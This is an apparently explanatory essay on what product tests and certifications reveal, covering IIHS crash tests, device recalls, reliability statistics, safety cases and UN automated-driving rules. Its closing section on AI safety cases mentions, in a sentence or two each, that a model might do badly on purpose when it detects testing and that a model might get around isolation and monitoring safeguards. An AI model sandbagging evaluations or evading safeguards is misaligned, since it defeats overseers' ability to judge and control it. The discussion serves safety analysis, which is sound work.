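The new barrier bends around the pillar as a real SUV does. It weighs 4,200 pounds and hits at 37 mph, up from 3,300 pounds and 31 mph, which gives it 82% more energy. IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* (2021) reports the new test's ratings for 20 small SUVs that had all rated good in the old one. One rated good, nine acceptable, eight marginal and two poor.

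All 20 had earned good scores for structure in the old test, but only eight did in the new one. In the worst, the Honda HR-V, the central pillar began to tear away from the frame, and the side of the car crushed inwards almost to the middle of the driver's seat. In IIHS's *Small car performance is a mixed bag in new side crash test* (2022), seven of 11 small cars were rated good or acceptable and four were rated poor.

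The new barrier hit the same side of the car as the old one, with dummies in the same seats, so this time no one had neglected an untested side. The SUVs differed in how much protection they had beyond what the old test required.

### The same crash with someone in the back

In 2022 IIHS updated its moderate overlap test by adding a second dummy, the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old, behind the driver. The speed, barrier and 40% overlap stayed the same. IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022) covers 15 small SUVs that all had good ratings in the original test. In the updated test, two were rated good, one acceptable, three marginal and nine poor. IIHS has since adjusted its criteria, which lowered the RAV4 from acceptable to marginal.

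The driver dummies were fine in all 15 crashes, apart from a slightly raised risk of foot injury in one. In nine of those crashes, measurements from the dummy behind the driver showed a high risk of head, neck or chest injuries.

Seat belts explain much of the difference. Front belts tighten as soon as a crash begins, then let out some webbing so that they don't crush the chest. Fewer than half of new vehicles had such belts in the back. In vehicles from model year 2007 onwards, people wearing belts in the back have a 46% higher risk of fatal injury than those in the front. Back seats used to be the safer place in this kind of crash. They haven't become more dangerous, but front seats have improved faster.

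IIHS has since used its annual awards to push carmakers to improve rear-seat safety. The number of winners fell from 71 to 48 after it tightened the rear-seat requirement for 2025 (ConsumerAffairs, *Minivans and pickups lag in rear seat safety, IIHS finds*). For any 2026 award, it required a good rating in the updated test (IIHS, 2026). By March, 63 vehicles had qualified, but none were minivans, which families buy largely for their back seats.

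In October, IIHS (2026) published ratings for six more vehicles. All six earned a good rating in the small overlap test, but in the updated moderate overlap test two were rated good, one acceptable, one marginal and two poor. One of the two rated good was the Nissan Kicks, which had been rated poor before Nissan changed its rear seat belts. The new rating applies to models built since that change in June 2026. If new belts can raise a car from the lowest rating to the highest, the lack of a test was probably a bigger obstacle to protecting rear passengers than the engineering was.

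### Whether better ratings mean fewer deaths

IIHS researchers have compared the ratings with deaths on US roads. Teoh and Lund (2011), in *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, used records of fatal crashes from 2000 to 2009 and national estimates of all crashes reported to the police. For each rating, they divided the number of drivers who died in left-side crashes by the number involved in them. They included only models with standard side airbags for the head and torso, so the results don't simply reflect the benefit of having airbags. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, did much the same for frontal crashes.

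Both studies adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. The table shows how much less likely drivers of better-rated vehicles were to die than drivers of poor-rated ones.

| Rating | Side test, deaths in left-side crashes | Small overlap test, deaths in frontal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 70% lower | 12% lower |
| Acceptable | 64% lower | 11% lower |
| Marginal | 49% lower | 5% lower (not statistically significant) |

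The second column probably understates what the small overlap test achieved. US crash records don't identify small overlap crashes, so Teoh and Monfort had to count every frontal crash. If small overlap crashes account for about a quarter of the deaths, and the rating makes no difference in other frontal crashes, then a 12% reduction overall means a reduction of nearly half in deaths from small overlap crashes.

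The findings warrant caution because IIHS staff were evaluating IIHS tests and didn't adjust for crash speed or whether the driver wore a seat belt. Only eight of the 72 groups of models in the side-crash study had poor ratings, so the 70% figure depends on a fairly small comparison group. An earlier study of the moderate overlap test, *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005), found a clear trend towards fewer deaths in better-rated vehicles, but not in every group of vehicles.

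But the side test's measurements, as well as the grades, support the case that better structures save lives. Mueller and colleagues cite a later analysis of those measurements, in which every 10 cm less intrusion at the central pillar was associated with a 25% lower risk of death. This link between risk and a physical measurement would be odd if the ratings only identified models that careful people buy.

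### Why improvements reach some people and not others

The death rates compare good-rated cars with poor-rated ones, while the later tests compare good-rated cars with each other in a type of crash or a seat that the original test did not cover. A carmaker that strengthens the driver's side saves drivers' lives but leaves passengers about as safe as before. Teoh and Monfort counted only drivers, so they would have found the same 12% even if passengers had gained nothing.

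Some design changes that protect people in one type of crash also protect them in others. When IIHS was designing the small overlap test, researchers tried several versions of the crash, and one vehicle did best in all of them. *Development of a frontal small overlap crashworthiness evaluation test* treats this as confirmation that changes that help in one version also help in the others. That seems reasonable for crashes that load the same corner of the car.

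Teoh and Lund also found that vehicles with better side ratings mostly had fewer deaths in other types of crash, which they attribute to stronger occupant compartments. A rigid compartment should help in many crashes, but this comparison used deaths per registered vehicle, so it may also reflect equipment such as electronic stability control, which prevents some crashes.

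## How much a pass reveals about what was not tested

Good-rated cars often did worse when IIHS changed the side, the barrier or the seat. Researchers have counted failures among other approved products too.

| Products that had passed | Failure counted | How many failed | Outside the original test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small SUVs rated good at the driver's front corner | Not good at the passenger's front corner | 6 of 7 (86%) | Yes |
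| Small SUVs rated good in the old side test | Not good against a heavier, faster barrier | 19 of 20 (95%) | Yes |
| Small SUVs rated good in the moderate overlap test | Not good with a dummy in the back | 13 of 15 (87%) | Yes |
| Euro 6 diesel models | Over 2.1 times the limit on the road at least once | 53 of 61 (87%) | Yes |
| Pulse oximeters that met the 2017 ISO standard | Failed the criteria expected in the next ISO standard | At least 7 of 28 (25%) | Partly |
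| Products with Common Criteria certificates | Known vulnerability | 362 of 5,356 (7%) | Sometimes |
| Devices with 510(k) clearance | Any recall | 3,012 of 28,246 (11%) | Seldom known |
| Devices with premarket approval | Serious recall | 68 of 193 (35%) | Seldom known |
| AI-enabled medical devices | Any recall | 60 of 950 (6%) | Seldom known |
| Online shops, presumed certified | Flaw that should have blocked certification | 1,031 of 1,203 (86%) | No |

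The car figures come from IIHS, the diesel figure from Meyer and colleagues, and the oximeter figure from *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment*. Janovsky and colleagues counted the vulnerabilities, and Rahaman and colleagues surveyed the shops. The recall figures come from Dubin and colleagues for cleared devices, Craven for approved ones, and Lee and colleagues for AI.

Craven also reports that 71.7% of the recalls of approved devices had causes that predated approval, though the tests may have covered some of these faults without detecting them.

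### Why averaging these rates would mislead

The plain average of the ten percentages is about 52%, which means nothing because each row counts something different.

The choice of denominator alone can greatly change a figure. The review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* cites a count in which 80 of the 113 most serious US recalls from 2005 to 2009 (71%) involved devices with 510(k) clearance. This is a share of recalls, so it mostly reflects how many devices take the 510(k) route. In the National Center for Health Research's *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*, the FDA defends the same route by comparing fewer than 150 recalls in five years with more than 120,000 devices, or about 0.1%. Dubin and colleagues' figure is 11%. To get 0.1%, the FDA appears to have divided five years of recalls by every device ever cleared, including many that may have left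 the market long ago.

Some failures are also more likely to be detected than others. A laboratory that crashes a car always gets a result, but a recall depends on somebody noticing a fault and reporting it. Faults can also take time to emerge. Janovsky and colleagues found known vulnerabilities for 5.4% of active certificates and 7.4% of archived ones, perhaps because the archived products had been around longer. Dhawan and colleagues found that plastic surgery devices cleared in 2013 had the highest recall rate, 13.2%. Rates were lower for devices cleared from 2020 onwards, but Dhawan and colleagues caution that these had had less time to be recalled.

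A "failure" in the table can be anything from a merely acceptable SUV to an implant that could kill someone. Only 11 of the 197 recalled plastic surgery devices had Class I recalls. These 11 were 0.34% of all plastic surgery devices in the sample.

The rows also cover different kinds of product, since the riskiest devices need premarket approval. Even among these, Craven reports serious recalls for 40.0% of the devices required to have a follow-up study and 22.6% of the others. The FDA may have asked for studies of the riskier devices, or the studies may have found more faults.

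Perhaps the biggest gap is that hardly any row compares certified products with uncertified ones. Where the law requires approval, few uncertified products exist. The exceptions are voluntary schemes such as the IIHS ratings, where researchers could compare death rates in good-rated and poor-rated cars. Janovsky and colleagues found similar kinds of flaw in certified products and open-source software, but that is little evidence of whether certified products have fewer flaws.

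### The most that a pass can reveal

Elementary probability sets a limit on how much a pass can reveal about something else. Let A be the event that a product passes the test, and B the event that it is sound on an untested property. Then

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A) ≤ P(B) / P(A)

The inequality holds because the products that are sound on B and also pass can't outnumber all the products that are sound on B.

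Suppose that, of 1,000 products, 950 pass test A and 500 are sound on B, a property the test does not cover. A buyer who picks a product at random has a 50% chance of getting one that is sound on B. At best, all 500 sound products are among the 950 that passed, and choosing a product that passed raises the chance to 500/950, or 52.6%. At worst, all 50 products that failed are sound on B, and the chance falls to 450/950, or 47.4%. A pass therefore changes the chance by at most 2.6 percentage points, however well the laboratory ran the test.

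Failing the test could be much more informative. In the best case for the test, all 50 products that failed are also unsound on B, so a buyer can use the result to avoid them. But when nearly every product passes a test, a pass can't give much reassurance about anything the test didn't measure.

Pass rates in device regulation are high enough for this limit to matter. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* cites a US government audit which found that the FDA cleared 90% of 13,199 510(k) submissions for class I and II devices from 2003 to 2007. Clearance could therefore multiply the probability that a device had any given untested property by at most 1.11 (1/0.90). For original premarket approvals, which had a 78% success rate, the maximum was 1.28 (1/0.78).

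The calculation, however, starts with the products that makers submitted, and makers usually fix or drop a product they expect to fail. A test that everything passes may already have had most of its effect during design, as the small overlap test has. Such a test can be very valuable even when buyers can no longer learn much from a pass.

A hard test can also reveal more. If 10% of products pass A and half are sound on B, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so it has no effect. A pass might then be excellent evidence about B, but only if something connects performance on A and B, such as a rigid occupant compartment that helps in several kinds of crash.

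### What happens when makers design for the test

The connection between A and B can also weaken over time. Suppose that before any crash testing, 40 of 100 car models are strong at the driver's front corner. Most of these are built alike on both sides, so 36 of them are also strong at the passenger's front corner, and none of the other 60 models are. At this point, a model with a strong driver's corner has a 90% chance of having a strong passenger's corner.

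A tester then starts rating the driver's corner, and makers add steel there to another 55 models. Now 95 models pass, but still only 36 protect the passenger, so a model that passes has a 38% chance of protecting the passenger. No car has become worse, and 55 have become safer for their drivers. But a buyer who relied on the old relationship would greatly overestimate the chance that a passing model protects the passenger.

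This is an example of Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's original version, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The paper distinguishes four ways this can happen, and the certification record contains a plausible case of each.

- Regressional: choosing the products with the best scores also selects for luck. Many oximeters could pass or fail depending on who took part, so the ones that passed probably included some lucky ones. This happens even if nobody tries to exploit the test.
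- Extremal: a relationship that held in the usual range breaks down outside it. Larger metal hip heads wore less in the standard walking test, but they also put greater forces on the joint between the head and the stem.
- Causal: the regulator's own action breaks the relationship. By encouraging carmakers to fix the driver's side first, IIHS made that side a worse guide to the passenger's.
- Adversarial: someone with different aims exploits the measure, as Volkswagen did with its defeat device.

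Economists have also modelled why an honest maker might neglect what nobody tests. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) considered a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In one example, a teacher paid according to test scores may spend less time on pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

In the simplest version, the worker has no preference between spending an hour on one task or the other. If the employer pays only for the measured task, the worker spends no time on the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a builder remodelling a house. The owner can easily measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, and the builder will do a reasonable amount of careful work without a bonus, the owner does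 best to pay a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality.

In a more general version, the best reward for the measured task depends on

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the worker's costs, is how much effort the unmeasured task loses for each extra unit on the measured one. If an extra hour on the tested part of a car takes half an hour from an untested part, and work on the untested part is three times as valuable, the result is 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, so rewarding the tested part would do more harm than good. If the ratio is negative, work on one task makes the other easier, and rewarding the tested part improves both.

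The model probably exaggerates the problem for product tests. A pass mark gives makers no reason to keep improving the tested part once they are safely above it, so they may have money left for other things. Companies also face lawsuits, recalls and damage to their reputations over some untested faults. The real-world evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss comes mostly from sales forces and fast-food restaurants. Still, the SUVs with extra structure only on the driver's side are roughly what the model would predict.

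### How much a clean run of trials can show

Engineers can run a product many times and count the failures, which allows a stronger conclusion about its failure rate than a single pass or fail does.

If a product fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, the probability of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that would still produce no failures at least 5% of the time, which is approximately 3/*n* when *n* is more than about 30. After *n* trials without a failure, one can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

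Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who claimed that their operations had no complications. They looked at published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder, none of which reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limit on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. They considered it premature or even irresponsible to call a technique the method of choice based on one such series.

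By the same rule, 3,000 trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A product with a true failure rate of exactly 0.1% would still have a 5% chance of passing all 3,000. If a maker can repeat the whole test and report only the best run, that confidence level no longer applies.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 30 situations, each repeated 100 times, and the product always behaves the same way in the same situation. The engineers then have only 30 trials' worth of evidence, and the upper limit is about 10%. The repeated evaluations that missed the EUCLEAK flaw may have had a similar problem.

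### One per cent of use that nobody sampled

The rule of three also requires the trials to be representative of real use. Let *u* be the share of use that the trials never sample. In the worst case the product fails every time in that share, so the guaranteed upper limit becomes

(1 − *u*) × 3/*n* + *u*

With 3,000 clean trials and 1% of use unsampled, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 1%, or about 1.1%. That is about eleven times the 0.1% given by the rule of three alone. Even with 300,000 clean trials of the same kind, the limit is still just over 1%, because testing the other 99% of use provides no guarantee about the unsampled 1%.

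A product is unlikely to fail every time someone uses it in an untested way. Engineers may have good reasons to think that untested uses resemble the tested ones. But those reasons come from their understanding of the product, not from the number of trials, and have sometimes been wrong. For example, tests of metal-on-metal hip implants with correctly placed parts did not show how fast the implants would wear once the parts shifted slightly.

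A test can also include too few people from a group to show much about that group. If an oximeter test includes only two people with dark skin, the minimum that the FDA has advised, and the device works for both, the exact one-sided 95% upper confidence limit for its failure rate in that group is 78% (1 − √0.05).

A certificate should state which uses its trials represent. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose certificates for AI systems that would specify an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. They acknowledge that the result depends heavily on how the tester samples those inputs.

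### Failure rates too low to test

Even perfectly representative trials become impractical when the acceptable failure rate is very low. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) estimates that this rate still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and one aircraft may have many critical systems.

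In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli say that cost rarely allows more than ten copies.

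Fixing faults as they appear doesn't make the method work. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the software less. In one military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, the estimated time to the next failure nearly quadrupled between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from six experimental programs and estimated that exposing just the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

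They do allow an exception for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. The exception doesn't cover an aircraft's flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second. Slower systems also tend to need more time for each input, and someone has to check every answer.

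Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after *t₀* hours without a failure. The chance of surviving another *t* hours is then

*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing, and only a 10% chance of running another 9,000. To have a 50% chance of running another billion hours without failing, it must first have run for a billion hours without failing.

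Very reliable systems can still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention US telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned how reliable the switches were by operating a great many of them, whereas a regulator has to decide before that kind of evidence exists.

### How far earlier evidence can help

Engineers usually start with some prior opinion. They may know how similar products performed, how carefully a team works or why a design should be safe, and they can combine this knowledge with the test results.

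*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much prior opinion can change the estimated upper limit on a risk. In its example, an established contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue show up on medical scans, causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. Doctors give a new agent to 167 patients and see no reactions. The rule of three puts the upper limit for the new agent at 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one. If experts had expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and had been 95% sure that its risk was below 0.75%, combining that opinion with the results from the 167 patients would lower the limit to 0.11%.

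Winkler and colleagues also criticise the rule of three for being cautious in only one direction. Using its upper limit for false alarms seems cautious about the test, but can make a serious illness look less likely. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule's upper limit gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while their own estimate, which drew on expert advice about the test, gave 5.3%.

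This is a persuasive case for using all the evidence, but the smaller upper limit for the contrast agent depends on the assumption that the new agent resembles the old one. The FDA makes much the same assumption when it clears a device by comparison with a predicate. If people have missed an important difference, the earlier evidence makes them more confident in the wrong answer. Starting from "no opinion" doesn't avoid the problem either. Winkler and colleagues tried several standard ways of expressing ignorance and got upper limits from almost zero to 1.8%.

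Littlewood and Strigini accept that earlier evidence helps, but doubt that it can help enough for the most demanding requirements. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the estimated chance that it will succeed again is 11/12. That is encouraging for an office program but hardly adequate for an aircraft. A long test without failures improves the estimate, but not dramatically. An engineer who has tested a system for only a thousand hours can justify claiming a typical life of a million hours only by essentially believing that claim before the test.

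Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can usefully quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and a company that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. This seems compatible with Littlewood and Strigini's result, which rules out demonstrating extreme reliability but allows more modest claims.

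Experts can also state how sure they are. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that some doubt about a safety claim almost always remains and that expert judgement will still matter. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a shutdown system fails less than once in 100,000 demands, but can't say how often it would fail if that belief is wrong. If it would then fail every time, the overall chance of failure on the next demand is just over 1%. To support a claim of one failure in 100,000 demands, the expert would need to reduce the 1% doubt about a thousandfold.

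## Safety cases for automated vehicles and for AI

Tests alone can't establish failure rates as low as people expect of a nuclear plant. In some dangerous industries, engineers therefore also have to write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use to the UK's nuclear industry in 1965. Safety cases later spread to offshore oil platforms, military aircraft and high-rise buildings, and now to automated vehicles and AI models.

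### How a safety case is built

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as a combination of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence establishes facts that people can trust, and an argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. The table shows part of a safety case for an imaginary driverless shuttle at a hospital.

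| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The shuttle is acceptably safe for carrying visitors from the car park to the hospital |
| Context | One fixed route, at up to 20 mph, in daylight, without snow or fog |
| Sub-claim | The shuttle will not hit people who step into its path |
| Argument | It detects people 30 metres away and can stop within 15 metres |
| Evidence | Track tests with dummies and measurements of braking distance |
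| Doubt | Someone could step out from behind a parked ambulance 5 metres ahead |

A pass-or-fail list would contain two items, detecting a dummy at 30 metres and stopping within 15 metres, and the shuttle would pass both. Nobody completing the list would have to think about ambulances. A safety case requires the company to explain why the two results show that the sub-claim is true, and a reviewer who reads the explanation might notice that they don't. The company could then slow the shuttle beside parked vehicles or ban parking along the route.

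The sub-claims normally come from a search for hazards, or potential sources of harm. Engineers try to eliminate each hazard, then reduce the likelihood or severity of any that remain. Someone must then accept the remaining risk. In the UK that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the person responsible may stop when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues stress that this work starts with the design and continues until the system is retired.

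A safety case can be long and still weak. If the top claim depends on ten independent sub-claims and the engineers are 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60% (0.95¹⁰). Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram so that reviewers can see which claims depend on which evidence. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that three quarters of UK military aircraft had safety cases that used one notation for such diagrams.

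### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports. The rules come in two texts because countries approve vehicles in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation can also work in countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

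Vehicle approval has mostly relied on fixed tests with pass marks. A Japanese official who helped lead the drafting told the forum that the new rules rely less on strict tests and more on the safety case, monitoring on the road and how the maker manages safety (UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026)).

The maker first needs a safety management system, a set of procedures covering the driving system's whole life, from development until after sale. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the draft, these procedures need periodic independent audits, both internal and external. As with ISO/IEC 42001, the auditor examines the organisation rather than how a particular car drives.

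The maker also has to test the system in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and show that the tests are credible. This matters most for simulation, because the maker can simulate millions of miles cheaply. If the simulated cameras produce clearer images in heavy rain than real ones do, more simulated miles will only add to false confidence in the system.

In the safety case, the maker uses these results to argue that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The maker must state the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to drive, including road types, speeds, weather, lighting and traffic. This serves much the same purpose as the "context" row for the hospital shuttle. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the system must drive at least as well as a "competent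 and careful human driver".

Once the vehicles are on the road, the maker must monitor them, investigate safety problems, report the serious ones to the authorities and use what it learns to update its list of hazards. The vehicles must also record safety data. Good monitoring could reveal a hazard that the safety case missed, though possibly only after someone has been hurt.

Sidley notes that the draft sets no numerical limits on performance. For example, the draft requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but doesn't specify how many collisions per million miles would be too many. A single number would be hard to choose, since a motorway lorry and a city taxi face different risks. But without one, two authorities could read the same safety case and reach opposite decisions. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum, has been preparing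 guidance to make authorities' interpretations more consistent. Its *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) was still due for refinement in September.

The definitions can also affect which hazards a maker has to address. In May 2026 an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users". The other experts noted that the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviour, and some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. They postponed a decision on the proposal.

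### What authorities still test and who judges the argument

Sidley reports that approval authorities can demand demonstrations, audits or further tests, and UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) covers "confirmatory testing". Authorities can therefore test the driving directly, but they use the results to check the maker's argument rather than to replace it.

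The rest of the vehicle still has to meet the older rules. At the same meeting, the forum amended about 90 other regulations so that they would apply to vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. A driverless car's brakes, for example, will still have to pass a fixed test, although no fixed test can cover every situation the car may encounter at a junction.

Under type approval, the authority that grants approval judges the safety case. A Swiss official asked whether the rules on an authority's competence also applied to countries that accept another country's approval, and a British official answered that they applied only to the country granting it. The accepting countries therefore depend on the granting authority's judgement. They could repeat a brake test in an afternoon, but reviewing a safety case takes far more time and expertise. Carmakers can often choose where to apply, which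 gives them a reason to prefer a lenient authority.

The US will probably use the rules differently. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US vehicle safety regulator, says each country decides whether to adopt the technical regulation and must tell the forum why if it can't. US law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, which is hard to reconcile with a broad argument about unreasonable risk. Sidley says the US will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules, but that the text may still influence US regulators and companies.

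*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, warns against treating the rules as "definitive validation" of the technology. The federation believes the true test will be experience on the road. It also points out that a car can drive well while its owner misunderstands when the system is in control.

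The approach may spread to other vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs describes a proposal from the UK and the European Commission to let manufacturers use simulation instead of some physical tests, with checks modelled on Regulation No. 185. The main carmakers' association has proposed an alternative.

### The Nimrod safety case

Critics worry that a safety case can become paperwork that confirms what its authors want to believe. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died.

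The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that escaped fuel had probably touched a very hot air pipe, a danger that had been part of the design for decades. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, but they had missed the danger.

Haddon-Cave found that many of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and so treated the safety case as a formality. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. Haddon-Cave also criticised the independent adviser, QinetiQ, for endorsing the work without proper scrutiny.

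Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a more general objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson would rather engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. She also complained that there was little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents.

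### Replies to the critics

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but recommended renaming them "risk cases", to remind authors to look for risks. He also recommended making them shorter and easier to understand. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the idea of risk cases.

Feakins and colleagues accept that a badly made safety case is only "paper safety". But they reply that a good one starts with a systematic search for hazards, which is close to what Leveson asks for, and that engineers keep revising it as they learn more. Specialists knew of the problem before the Nimrod inquiry reported. In 2008 Tim Kelly, a leading developer of the method, criticised safety cases that sit on a shelf after approval.

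Others have tried to build criticism into the method. The people writing the safety case record each objection beside the claim it threatens and must answer it before closing it. A separate team can also look for objections and get credit for finding them. In the hospital example, someone on that team would have a good reason to walk the route and notice the ambulances.

These changes should help, but it is not quite enough to reply that safety cases work when people do them properly. The card industry defended its security standard similarly, saying that no breached company had really been compliant. The Nimrod team had an official method and an independent adviser but still missed a fatal danger. Leveson's complaint about evidence is also hard to answer, because an industry tends to introduce safety cases for all its installations at once, so there is no similar group without them to compare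 against.

Fixed tests have an advantage here because wishful thinking can't change a car's stopping distance, although it can affect which tests people choose and what they conclude from a pass. A safety case at least puts those conclusions in writing, so others can challenge them. This makes the authorities' power to run their own tests under the UN rules particularly important.

### How failed tests become a claim that a model is harmless

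AI researchers started adapting safety cases in earnest in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. *Safety Cases*, a UK AI Security Institute paper by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, argues that safety cases could help show decision-makers that a model is safe.

That year, Goemans and colleagues published one of the first detailed safety case templates, for arguing that a model can't carry out dangerous cyberattacks. Models have since become too capable for this kind of argument, called an inability argument, to work in some of the areas where it once applied, but it remains the simplest way to get from a test result to a safety claim.

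Suppose a developer wants to claim that its model can't help a beginner shut down a power company. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model fails a set of proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes for the real attack.
2. The proxy tasks cover the danger, so any model that could enable the real attack would succeed at one or more of them.
3. The testers drew out the model's full ability.
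4. Therefore, the model can't enable the attack.

The conclusion does follow if the premises are true. The difficulty is in establishing them, and the test results directly support only the first.

Testers can't let a model attack a real power company, so they might ask it to break into a simulated control network. If the model succeeds in 2% of its attempts, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has about an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), even though a tester might call that 2% rate a failure. To count as failing, the model should have to fail every time in as many attempts as a real attacker could make.

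The second premise is easier to defend if the proxy task is simpler than the real attack. A model that can't break into a simple simulated network probably can't break into a well-defended real one. If the proxy is too easy, a model that isn't dangerous may pass it, causing a false alarm. A proxy that is too hard or too different is worse, because a dangerous model might fail it. For instance, a model that is bad at breaking into networks might be very good at writing messages that persuade an employee to reveal a password.

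Feakins and colleagues criticise the 2024 template because it gives evidence for the claim that the system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. This is like reporting the shuttle's braking distance without explaining why that distance protects people who step into the road.

For the third premise, the testers need to give the model good instructions, suitable tools and enough time, and perhaps extra training on similar tasks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists drawing out a model's full capabilities among the things developers' policies call for. A model might also do badly on purpose if it can tell that it is being tested. A model that fails today may succeed next year with better tools, so the conclusion needs an expiry date.

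In this kind of argument, a tester who makes little effort to get good work out of a model will nearly always make it look safer, because the reassuring result is that the model fails at the task. A careless crash test, by contrast, might make a car look either safer or more dangerous.

A developer that is 90% sure of each of the three premises may still have considerable doubt about the conclusion, because the chance that all three are true could be as low as 70%.

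### When a model is capable of the harm

An inability argument fails once the model passes the proxy tasks. *Path to Astra*, published by OpenAI in September 2026, reports that the Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore had to argue that its safeguards would prevent serious harm, since it couldn't claim that Astra was unable to cause it.

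A safeguards argument needs different evidence. The developer might limit who can use the model, block dangerous requests, confine the model to an isolated computer system and monitor what it does. The developer then has to show that determined attackers, or the model itself, can't get around these measures.

A safety case also has to consider whether several safeguards could fail together. Three safeguards that each stop 90% of attacks let through one in 1,000 if they fail independently, but they could let through as many as one in 10 if the same trick defeats all three.

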